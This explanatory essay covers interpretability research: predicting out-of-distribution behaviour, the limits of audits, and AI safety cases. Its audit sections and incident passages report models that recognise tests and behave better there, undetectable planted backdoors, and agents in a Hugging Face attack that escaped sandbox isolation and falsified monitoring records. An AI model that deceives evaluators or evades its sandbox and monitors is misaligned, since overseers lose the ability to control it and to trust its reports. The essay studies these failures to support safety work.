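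The four-direction version lost accuracy because a direction that matters only in rare situations contributes little to the variation in ordinary data, so a method that ranks directions by variation will discard it. The second simplification used no data and still failed, so data-driven choices are not the only problem. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code when they tested them on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were larger where the model had to use one feature precisely, as in matching brackets, and smaller where several nearby clues could each indicate the next character.

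Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can have a similar weakness, because the concepts an SAE finds depend on the text used to train it. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 case study by Kissane and colleagues in which a refusal feature identified from chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text. This fits Smith and colleagues' finding that what an SAE discards matters mostly for unfamiliar prompts.

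Lee and colleagues rate four families of interpretability methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none meets all three criteria. They rate attention patterns worst, failing them on all three. Li and colleagues' forecasts suggest that the failing mark for prediction is too harsh, at least when researchers can calibrate the pattern on many networks.

### When correlation is enough

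Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably signal its behaviour. The attention heads that Li and colleagues used to predict behaviour are a counterexample, since some worked against that behaviour and others had no measurable effect on it. The two studies' results are still compatible, because each study made a different kind of prediction.

Li and colleagues compared many networks that had been trained in similar ways. Whatever made a network learn the nesting rule also tended to produce hierarchical heads, so the heads could be evidence that a network had learned the rule even if they didn't carry it out. Geneticists can use a marker to predict a disease in the same way, even if the marker doesn't cause it. The correlation should hold if new networks are trained in much the same way. In the hardest test, where the settings were new,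 the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.73.

Huang and colleagues compared many inputs given to a single network. A probe trained on familiar inputs can rely on any activation that correlates with correct answers, such as one that responds to dollar signs. That activation no longer helps when the inputs use a different currency. A variable the network uses to compute its answer is a more reliable predictor, because an error in it is likely to cause an error in the answer.

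But a feature with a causal role is not necessarily a good predictor. In Huang and colleagues' results, some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily even when it goes on to make a mistake. Li and colleagues' correlation of 0.24 also shows that a causal test on familiar data may not reveal what a component does elsewhere. Huang and colleagues' variables did carry over, but on tasks where the correct algorithm had not changed.

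Each approach has a serious limitation for a developer with one large model. Li and colleagues, and Brown and Young in their work on mazes, needed dozens of comparable networks whose behaviour on new inputs they could observe. Huang and colleagues needed only one model, but they had to know how it solves the task and what counts as a right answer.

### Attempts in 2026

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, combined a comparison across networks with an analysis of circuits. They studied 48 image classifiers and extracted the circuit that each one uses for each class of object, such as dogs or houses, in different styles of picture. Their idea is that a robust classifier should use nearly the same circuit for a dog in every style, and different circuits for dogs and houses. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the circuit for class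 $i$ in one style and class $j$ in another, and there are $c$ classes, the score is

$$\text{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii} \;-\; \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} S_{ij}$$

If two classes have same-class similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 (mean 0.75) and cross-class similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 (mean 0.25), the score is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$.

Ranking the classifiers by this score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy on an unfamiliar style, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The best of three standard measures that compare activations instead of circuits reached 0.58. Banerjee and colleagues report that the score can be computed without data from the unfamiliar style.

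The paper also proves that the ranking becomes correct as the number of sampled styles grows, but the proof assumes that a classifier with higher accuracy on unfamiliar data always has a higher true score. A developer would mostly want to know whether that assumption holds, and the evidence for it comes from the same experiments. The classifiers also ranged from simple networks to vision transformers, so the score may partly reflect which architectures are better, just as depth explained much of the result for the bracket networks.

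A public competition comes closer to testing predictions on modern language models. In the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), entrants start with an olympiad-level mathematics problem that a model has solved. They must predict whether the model will also answer most variants of it correctly, for example when the sides of a triangle have different lengths. For each problem, mathematicians write a short program that can generate new variants and their answers. The test uses 30 unpublished problems and at least eight strong models, or roughly 240 predictions, and entrants cannot see the results beforehand.

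In the organisers' first baselines, which used an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on the last word of the problem was right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned was right about 69% of the time. The uncertainties were 7.5 and 10 percentage points respectively, so the classifier may not be better than the probe. Entrants may use any signal, including statistics that don't require access to the network's internals. A high winning score would therefore show that robustness is predictable, but someone would still have to check whether using the internals had helped. The organisers planned to publish the final results on 1 December 2026.

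None of these studies predicted how a leading commercial model would act in situations nobody had tested. To test such predictions, one team would study the model's activations on ordinary inputs and make specific forecasts, such as how often the model would exceed its instructions on tasks ten times the usual length. A second team would make its own forecasts from the model's outputs and training history alone. Both teams would submit their forecasts before a third team ran the tests.

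The second team is essential. Someone guessing at random would get at least 15 of 20 yes-or-no predictions right only about 2% of the time, so even a short list could show that the first team was not merely guessing. But the second team might do as well by extrapolating from earlier behaviour, as Jones and colleagues did. Only a consistent advantage over the second team would show that looking inside had helped.

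## Whether an incomplete explanation can rule a behaviour out

In Li and colleagues' bracket networks, a hierarchical head was good evidence that a network had learned to check nesting. But about a third of the multilayer networks that followed the nesting rule had no such head, so failing to find one was weak evidence that a network hadn't learned it. Developers have the same problem when they want to show that a model contains nothing that would lead it to deceive its users, because nobody has a complete explanation of any large model.

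### Finding a mechanism and excluding one

A single experiment can support the claim that a mechanism exists. When researchers activated Claude's familiar-name features while asking about Michael Batkin, the model invented an answer. This showed that these features can cause hallucination, even though most of the network remained unexplained.

The claim that no mechanism for a behaviour exists is much harder to support. Let $c$ be any part of the network or combination of parts, and let $x$ be any input. The two claims about a behaviour $B$ are

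$$\exists\, c, x:\ c \text{ causes } B \text{ on } x \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall\, c, x:\ c \text{ does not cause } B \text{ on } x$$

One example of a behaviour proves that a network can produce it. To establish that the network never produces it, researchers have to account for the whole network.

Sharkey and colleagues credit Olah (2023) with the hope that interpretability could support the claim that nothing in a model would make it deliberately misbehave. They think this would require much better methods for dividing a network into parts and for describing what the parts do. Narrower claims might be possible sooner. If researchers could list every component, even rough labels might show that no component concerned biological weapons, in which case the model probably could not explain how to make one. Researchers call this approach enumerative safety.

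A complete list of a model's components, with rough labels, is better for showing that the model lacks certain knowledge than that it lacks a certain intention. A model that refuses questions about biological weapons has to recognise them, so the list would include some components that respond to the subject. Rough labels would not show whether those components help the model to refuse or to answer. The same problem arises with deception, because features that recognise it are hard to tell apart from mechanisms that produce it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a monitor can flag both. That doesn't help someone trying to prove that a model won't deceive, since almost any capable model will recognise deception.

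Most current research also explains how a model makes a single prediction, whereas an agent's behaviour can extend over thousands of steps. The attack on Hugging Face included ordinary steps such as reading a file and posting a message. A list of mechanisms for single steps might therefore contain nothing alarming, even if the steps together formed an attack.

Mechanistic anomaly detection would not require researchers to label everything. They would record which mechanisms are active when a model behaves well, then flag any action that relies on different ones. But they would have to know what counts as one mechanism. Sparse autoencoders show which features are active, and Sharkey and colleagues note that active features are not the same as active mechanisms.

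### Measuring what an explanation leaves out

Researchers can at least measure how much of a network's activity an explanation reproduces. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The simplest measure is the reconstruction error, which compares the SAE's output $\hat{x}$ with the true activations $x$:

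$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 0, and an SAE that always returned the average would score 1.

This error does not show whether the missing part affects the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore insert the reconstruction in place of the real activations, let the model continue from there, and measure its loss. They often report the loss recovered:

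$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the original model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when every activation at that point is set to zero. With illustrative losses of 2.00, 2.18 and 12.00, the loss recovered is (12.00 − 2.18)/(12.00 − 2.00), or 98.2%.

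The GPT-4 autoencoder has the same score, but Gao and colleagues consider the measure misleading. Setting the activations to zero damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. They prefer to estimate the pretraining compute needed to train a model that matches GPT-4's loss when GPT-4 runs on the reconstruction. They found that this was 10% of the compute used for GPT-4.

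The two figures describe the same autoencoder. They differ so much because lowering the loss even slightly late in training takes a great deal of compute. In the illustration, the rise from 2.00 to 2.18 is tiny compared with the damage from deleting the activations, but it could undo the improvement from the last nine-tenths of the training compute. A model trained with a tenth of the compute can still do most of the same things, so this doesn't mean that the SAE explains 10% of GPT-4.

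Both figures also have a narrow scope, because Gao and colleagues used activations from one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, and passages of 64 tokens. An explanation that covered this layer perfectly could still omit a behaviour that depends on a long conversation.

A perfect reconstruction score doesn't guarantee an explanation either. Gao and colleagues observe that an SAE with unlimited features could give every possible activation its own feature. Its reconstruction error would be zero, but it would explain nothing. The features also need accurate descriptions. In one of their examples, the feature fired 97% of the time when its description implied it would, but the description covered only 56% of the times the feature fired. Someone ruling out a behaviour would need to know what happens in the other 44%.

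More recent results look better. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from a Qwen model, its loss rose by 2.9%. If a tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by about 11%, which is a plausible round figure and not a measurement, that rise is equivalent to losing a little under half of the training compute. The rise comes from removing the weak activations alone, before anyone has tried to describe the strong ones. Cammarata's disputed audit of Qwen3-32B, which thezvi quotes, left 2–4% of neuron poles unexplained. In a network with a million neurons, each with two poles, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

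### What a small remainder can hold

All these measures are averages over ordinary text, and rare behaviour hardly affects an average. Suppose a model does something unusual on one token in a million, and leaving this behaviour out of an explanation adds 5 units of loss each time it occurs. The average loss then rises by 0.000005. An explanation that raises the loss by 0.18, as in the example above, could be missing 36,000 behaviours of this kind.

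The SAE is trained to optimise the same average, so it gains little from learning a feature for something so rare. Its training data may also contain too few examples. Gao and colleagues trained their SAE on 40 billion tokens, which would contain a one-in-a-billion feature about 40 times. They count a feature as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, and 7% of the SAE's 16 million features met this definition. A working feature that fires once in 100 million tokens would not fire in 90% of 10-million-token samples, so researchers would usually count it as dead too.

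Larger SAEs make smaller errors, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted their results much better when it included some error that remains at any size. They suggest that some of this remaining error may be unstructured noise, which could not hide anything of interest. But they also consider it possible that the activations contain kinds of structure that SAEs cannot capture, in which case every SAE, however large, would miss the same things.

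An explanation that covers most of a network could miss rare trivia in the last 2%, but it would be less likely to miss an elaborate scheme. A model that pursued a hidden aim for months would need to plan, keep track of what its overseers know, and adjust what it tells them. This would probably involve many components, and some of them should turn up in the explanation.

A model already has most of the abilities that a harmful behaviour needs, such as planning and reasoning about what other people know, because it uses them for legitimate tasks. A harmful model might differ from a harmless one only in when it uses them. For example, Turner and colleagues caused broad misalignment with a rank-one update, which is a very small change to the network. So an explanation could describe nearly all the computation behind a harmful behaviour and still omit the part that triggers it.

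### Backup components

Researchers often test whether a component matters by ablating it, which can mislead them when another component can do the same job. Suppose a behaviour occurs whenever $A$ or $B$ is active. Removing either one alone changes nothing, because the other still produces the behaviour. Someone who tests one component at a time will conclude that neither is involved.

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues found a version of this in GPT-2 small. They studied sentences like the one about Anna and Ben, in which the model has to supply the right name, and identified the attention heads that copy the name to the end. When they removed these heads, other heads that had previously contributed little began to copy the name, and the model did the task almost as well as before.

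Testing combinations of components would reveal such backups, but there are too many combinations to test. A thousand components form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and each might need testing on many inputs.

Backups also make it risky to assume that removing a behaviour's known mechanism has removed the behaviour, which may return through another mechanism on untested inputs. In Li and colleagues' bracket networks, an ablation that had little effect on familiar strings had large effects on new ones. Similarly, Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow changes to what is already in a network, so a model can appear to have lost an ability that a simple change would restore.

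Researchers can run the opposite experiment, keeping only the proposed mechanism and deleting everything else, as OpenAI's researchers did with their sparse models. If the behaviour survives, the mechanism is enough to produce it. But this too shows only that one such mechanism exists, because the deleted parts may have contained another.

### What a clean audit is worth

An audit that finds nothing can still be useful evidence, even if it falls far short of proof. How useful depends on how often the audit would have found a problem. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the audit, that a model has some harmful hidden behaviour. Let $d$ be the detection rate, the probability that the audit flags a model that has it, and let $f$ be the false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags a model that doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the behaviour is present after a clean audit is

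$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

With a prior probability of 10%, a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, this is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.02}{0.875} \approx 2.3\%$$

The next table keeps the prior and the false-alarm rate the same and changes only the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Probability after a clean audit |
|---|---|
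| 99% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2.3% |
| 42% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 10.0% |

Anthropic's combined auditing agents identified the objective planted in their test model 42% of the time. At a rate of 5%, the audit would flag harmful and harmless models equally often, so its result wouldn't help distinguish them.

Researchers can estimate $d$ for behaviours they plant themselves, but nobody knows $d$ for kinds of behaviour that no one has thought of. Reporting a single value of $d$ can hide this difference. Suppose the 10% prior consists of 5% for a familiar kind of problem, which the audit detects 80% of the time, and 5% for an unfamiliar kind, which it flags only as often as it flags a harmless model. A clean audit then lowers the total to 6.3%, and more than four-fifths of what remains is the unfamiliar kind. Even a perfect detector for familiar problems would leave a probability of 5.3%, so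 improving the detector on known examples could not lower the probability below that.

For some behaviours, it may be impossible to raise the detection rate. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, in some kinds of model, someone who controls the training can plant a behaviour that no efficient procedure can detect. In certain cases, this holds even if the procedure has full access to the model's parameters. The proof assumes that certain standard problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. The result matters most to someone who receives a model from a developer they don't trust. It does not show that ordinary training ever hides behaviour so well.

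### Internal evidence in developers' decisions

Formal bounds exist only for very small networks, so developers have to decide without proof whether to train or release a model. Some now organise their evidence as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries where accidents can kill people.

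A developer can sometimes defend the claim that a model is acceptably safe without showing that it is free of any harmful mechanism. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers can't rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, deliberately do badly on tests, or undermine monitoring. Sharkey and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Roger Grosse to include evidence from SAE features in such a case, by monitoring them for signs of sabotage or deception. They note that it would be difficult to confirm that the features capture every worrying kind of reasoning.

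OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, after the year's incidents. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

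Most of the reported measures in the proposal concern behaviour and containment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists reviews of training data, attacks on the company's own sandboxes, tamper-proof records and live monitoring. Developers would also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further training. The guidelines do not cover deployment.

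OpenAI's monitoring does use internal evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers read the model's activations at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. The system adds about 20% to the compute for the activity it monitors. It looks for signs that something is happening now, so it doesn't depend on any claim about what the rest of the network contains.

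Anthropic comes closer to claiming that a behaviour is absent in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), where one of the main claims is "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". The company is more cautious about unknown misalignment that depends on context, claiming only that the expected harm from it is low. This distinction is sensible given Dubiński and colleagues' results, in which models that passed the standard questions misbehaved when the prompt resembled their training data. Anthropic lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

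The August report also raised Anthropic's rating of the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". A few observed incidents were therefore enough to weaken the company's confidence and change the rating, as one would expect when the rating depends partly on a claim that some behaviours are absent.

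Outside reviewers have doubts about the method but accept the rating. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that METR questioned how an Anthropic risk report had reached its conclusion but agreed that the risk was low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later system card, thezvi tentatively accepts the same rating but complains that such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes".

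The clearest case of an interpretability finding that changed a safety assessment is still Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose misbehaviour reappeared when researchers used a steering vector to suppress its recognition of tests. In Bayes' rule, $d$ falls when a model recognises a test, and the steering vector raised it again. The researchers did not have to explain the whole network, because they used its internals to make a behavioural test more sensitive and did not try to show that the network contained no harmful mechanism.

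### Whether imperfect methods add up

Developers who cannot rule a behaviour out with one method usually combine several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection that can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alert if another layer fails. OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it has the least confidence in a model's behaviour, and it now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. A sandbox limits the damage from a harmful behaviour even if nobody has found its mechanism.

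Combining audits can also make a clean result much more informative. Suppose three methods each detect half of harmful models and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If a model has a 10% prior probability of being harmful, one clean result lowers that probability to 5.5%. Three clean results lower it to 1.6% if the methods are independent, but it stays at 5.5% if they always agree.

Anthropic's claim about pervasive misalignment depends on adding up evidence in this way. The company cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the training the current models received, and its assessment of their alignment. It uses only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" for what each of these supports, but concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely". The stronger conclusion is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence are at least partly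 independent. But if models can recognise tests and behave better in them, the record of earlier models and the assessment of current ones could both be too favourable. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that safeguards can fail together. The agents got around the isolation meant to contain them, and some also falsified the records that a monitor would rely on. A more capable model might be better at both. OpenAI rightly concludes that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, but a second safeguard helps less if the same abilities defeat both.

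A sceptic can also object that a list of safeguards addresses only anticipated failures. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praises OpenAI's guidelines and thinks they would be a large improvement if fully implemented. But he worries about their reliance on enumerating risks, and doubts that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. In the Bayesian example, unanticipated failures are the 5.3% that remains after an audit with a perfect detector for familiar problems.

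Defenders of layered safeguards can argue that the remainder, even if it isn't zero, is smaller than with any single method, and that developers have nothing better. This is a good argument for using every available method but a weaker one for releasing a model, because a developer can also wait, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

An experiment could show how far the methods fail independently. One team would prepare 40 models with many kinds of harmful behaviour, mix them with harmless models, and not tell the people who build the detection tools which kinds it had included. Several other teams would examine every model, each using a different method. If three methods each miss half of the harmful models independently, about 5 of the 40 should be missed by all three. If they miss the same ones, the number should be close to 20. Forty models would be enough to tell these results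 apart. Auditing experiments so far have mostly compared how well methods do, whereas this one would record which models each method missed.

The harmful models would still contain only behaviours that somebody had thought to plant. Real incidents avoid this problem. According to thezvi's outline, OpenAI's guidelines include backtesting, in which a developer applies its tests to past cases. If developers keep copies of a model from before an incident, they can run every internal and behavioural method on those copies and see which would have given a warning. There are few incidents, though, and they include only the failures that somebody eventually noticed.

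## Whether understanding carries over to a more capable system

Much of what researchers know about why Claude hallucinates comes from studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic has since replaced with more capable models. Developers release new models every few months, so most explanations describe a model that will soon be out of date. How much of an explanation still applies to a new model depends partly on how that model gained its abilities.

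A developer can make a system more capable without changing the network, by giving it more time to reason or tools such as a web browser. The parameters stay the same, so any mechanism researchers found is still there, but the inputs change. After an hour of work, a model is mostly reading its own notes and the output of its tools, which may look nothing like the prompts researchers used to test their explanation of the mechanism.

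Further training starts from the model's existing parameters, so each neuron in the new network has a counterpart in the old one, and researchers can check an explanation part by part. Some parts will have changed their function. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes this drift as perhaps the most challenging problem in guiding training with interpretability, because tools built for the earlier model become outdated. The company's results suggest that this can happen slowly. Its researchers trained a probe for hallucinations on a frozen copy of a model, then used the probe to supply rewards during reinforcement learning. The probe could still detect hallucinations in the model after this training.

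A larger model trained from scratch has no such counterparts. The linear probe for Gemma 2 9B has one weight for each of 3,584 activations, so it cannot be applied to the activations of a wider network. Researchers could still carry over a general claim, such as "the model declines to answer unless it recognises the name", or a method for finding the mechanism again. New commercial models often combine a larger network with different training and more reasoning time, so a developer may have to rely on such claims and methods.

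### What scaling laws predict

The best-established regularity across model sizes is the scaling law for loss, which Simon and colleagues describe as a power law within a family of architectures. A common version is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large both became. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to over 400 language models and got $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives a loss of $1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, it gives $1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 \approx 1.81$. Other researchers have since disputed the exact constants, but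 the smooth decline is well supported.

Developers can therefore forecast a large model's loss from much smaller models. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so the forecast gives almost no information about how the model will behave. A model with a loss of 1.81 could tell evaluators the truth or tell them what they want to hear. The formula also describes only pretraining, and developers shape much of a model's behavior later.

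### Circuits that recur at different sizes

There is some evidence that networks of different sizes also solve tasks in similar ways. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed circuits in Pythia, a family of open language models, over 300 billion tokens of training and at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. An ability and the kinds of component responsible for it tended to emerge after a similar number of tokens in models of different sizes. However, the particular components in a circuit sometimes changed considerably, even late in training. A list of the attention heads in a circuit could therefore become outdated while the model still did the task in much the same way.

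Circuits in larger models also had more components, which makes them longer explanations to read. If *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counts connections in the usual way, its circuits grew from roughly 1,100 connections in the smallest Pythia model it tested to 6,600 in one with 1.4 billion parameters. The share of connections that the circuits retained still fell, from 29–32% to 2.5–3.2%, because the total number of connections rose from about 3,600 to 231,000.

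The larger circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour less completely. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they retained 83–94% of its accuracy on the task, about as much as in the smallest model. But their predicted probabilities, which cover other possible answers as well as the correct one, matched the full model's less closely. KL divergence, a standard measure of this gap, roughly doubled, from 0.23–0.27 to 0.51–0.65.

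Nobody knows whether these patterns hold in leading models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied models of up to 4 billion parameters and found a trade-off between how consistent a circuit is across examples of one task and how much it differs from the circuits for other tasks. The paper says this trade-off may persist or disappear in larger models.

Evidence about representations covers a wider range of systems. Simon and colleagues cite studies in which networks with different architectures, training data or random starting points came to represent their inputs in similar ways. The similarity grew with size and performance, and even language and vision models became more alike. If this continues, a concept that researchers have located in one model should be easier to find in its successor. But a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, which they also cite, found that the apparent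 convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Even if two models represent deception in the same way, they could differ in how often they deceive.

Some behavioural findings carry over to new models even when no one knows the circuits behind them. Emergent misalignment, first found in GPT-4o, also occurred in models from three other companies, so a developer has good reason to expect it in a new model. The size of the effect is harder to predict, since the rate of misaligned answers varied about twofold in Vetter and colleagues' experiments.

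### Induction heads

The best-known sudden change inside language models is the formation of induction heads, which let a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tracked this change in 34 models during training, the largest with 13 billion parameters (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by subtracting its loss on the 50th token of a passage from its loss on the 500th. A more negative score means that the model makes better use of what it has read. In models with at least two layers, the score dropped sharply early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, then changed little. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models cannot form these heads in the usual way, and their scores did not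 drop like this. The researchers confirmed the connection in small models by ablating the heads, but their evidence for the largest models was mostly correlational.

An induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and neither is much use for induction without the other. That may be why induction heads develop so abruptly, as the paired factors in deep linear networks do.

An accurate explanation of one of these models after 2 billion tokens of training would have been badly incomplete after 5 billion. This abrupt change showed up as only a small bump in the overall loss curve. But it came at about the same point in models of very different sizes, so researchers who had seen it in small models could have predicted it in large ones.

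Other circuits form gradually. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) studied a neuron in a Pythia model that is active on German text. Early in training, the model developed this neuron and independently learned many common German letter and word sequences. Its predictions of those sequences then slowly came to depend on the neuron. A researcher could have labelled every part correctly at that early stage without anticipating the circuit that later connected them.

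### Emergent abilities and how to measure them

Larger models also seem to gain some abilities suddenly. In 2022, Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition, but the 13-billion-parameter version did much better.

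Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the choice of measure. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its errors are independent. If its accuracy on each step is $p$, it succeeds with probability $p^{10}$. Raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.99 increases its success rate from 35% to 90%.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
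|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | almost 0% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

On the hundred-step task, a model with 95% accuracy per step looks incapable, although it is more accurate at each step than a model with 90%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, several apparent jumps became smooth curves. With larger test sets, they also found small but real abilities in models that had seemed to have none.

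This reply explains many sudden gains without any new mechanism, and it gives developers a practical way to predict them. But the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. An agent that completes a ten-step intrusion nine times out of ten is much more dangerous than one that completes it a third of the time, even if skill at each step improved smoothly from one to the other. Evaluators also have to know what the steps are to use the formula, which assumes that a mistake is final, whereas a capable agent may notice and correct it.

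The choice of measure does not explain every case either. In 2024, Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with measures that gave partial credit. The induction-head result also does not depend on an all-or-nothing score. Evidently, skills can change suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and this still needs an explanation.

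### The quanta model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They assume that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. Some skills help with many predictions and others with very few. Ranked by how often they help, the $k$th skill matters for a share of predictions

$$p_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

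The network learns the most widely useful skills first. Every prediction for which it lacks the necessary skill adds the same avoidable loss, so the avoidable loss that remains after $n$ skills is proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha}$$

If doubling a network's number of parameters, $N$, doubles the number of skills it can hold, its avoidable loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, the same form as in the scaling law.

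No single skill is visible in this curve. With $\alpha = 0.34$, the thousandth skill removes only about $0.34/1{,}000$, or 0.034%, of the remaining avoidable loss. But on the few predictions that need that skill, all of the avoidable loss disappears at once.

The model also relates the two exponents in the scaling law. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn any skill, it learns the $n$ most common skills, where $D\,p_n$ equals that number. So $n$ grows as $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ and the avoidable loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. For $\alpha = 0.34$, the data exponent is 0.25, fairly close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. This single match is weak evidence, and Simon and colleagues mention several rival explanations of scaling laws, including the shape of the data and superposition.

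Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on networks that had to learn many separate logical tasks, some much more common than others. The networks learned each task abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly. Real language models fit the idea less well. As they grow, the loss falls suddenly on some tokens but gradually on others, perhaps because the latter depend on several skills.

If the quanta model is roughly right, explanations of a network's old skills should remain useful as it adds new ones. The scaling law would then predict the total amount of new skill, but not whether it includes finding flaws in software. The quanta model also doesn't account for networks that stop using old skills. Carroll and colleagues' networks did this when they moved away from ridge regression and began to memorise, so an explanation can become wrong as well as incomplete.

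### Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers can avoid some repeated work by studying only what has changed, which they call model diffing. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that describes two models with one dictionary of features. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the activations of the old and new models on the same text, the crosscoder computes

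$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_A x_A + W_B x_B + b), \qquad \hat{x}_A = D_A f + c_A, \qquad \hat{x}_B = D_B f + c_B$$

Each feature has one arrow in the old model, a column of $D_A$, and another in the new model, a column of $D_B$. Training penalises long arrows, so a feature that helps to rebuild only one model's activations should have a short arrow in the other. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the two arrows, researchers look at

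$$r = \frac{\lVert d_B \rVert}{\lVert d_A \rVert + \lVert d_B \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, and a value near 1 suggests that the new model gained it in training. But the same penalty can make a shared feature look new by shrinking a vector that should be there.

It is hard to find what narrow fine-tuning changed with an ordinary crosscoder, because the original and fine-tuned models are nearly the same and shared features fill up the dictionary. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for features that the models don't share, and uses that part to represent the differences between their activations. It tested this on ten models with behaviour that researchers had trained into them, including several with emergent misalignment. A method succeeded if it found a feature that explained the behaviour and could produce it through steering. The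 new method succeeded on all ten models, an earlier method called DSF on six, and two versions of a standard crosscoder on five and four.

Ten out of ten is a good result, but the test was small. By the calculation used for clean test records, the result is compatible with missing as many as 26% of such cases. Each behaviour also came from narrow training, whereas a new commercial model differs from the last in thousands of ways, most of them harmless. A complete list of those changes could therefore be almost as hard to understand as the model itself.

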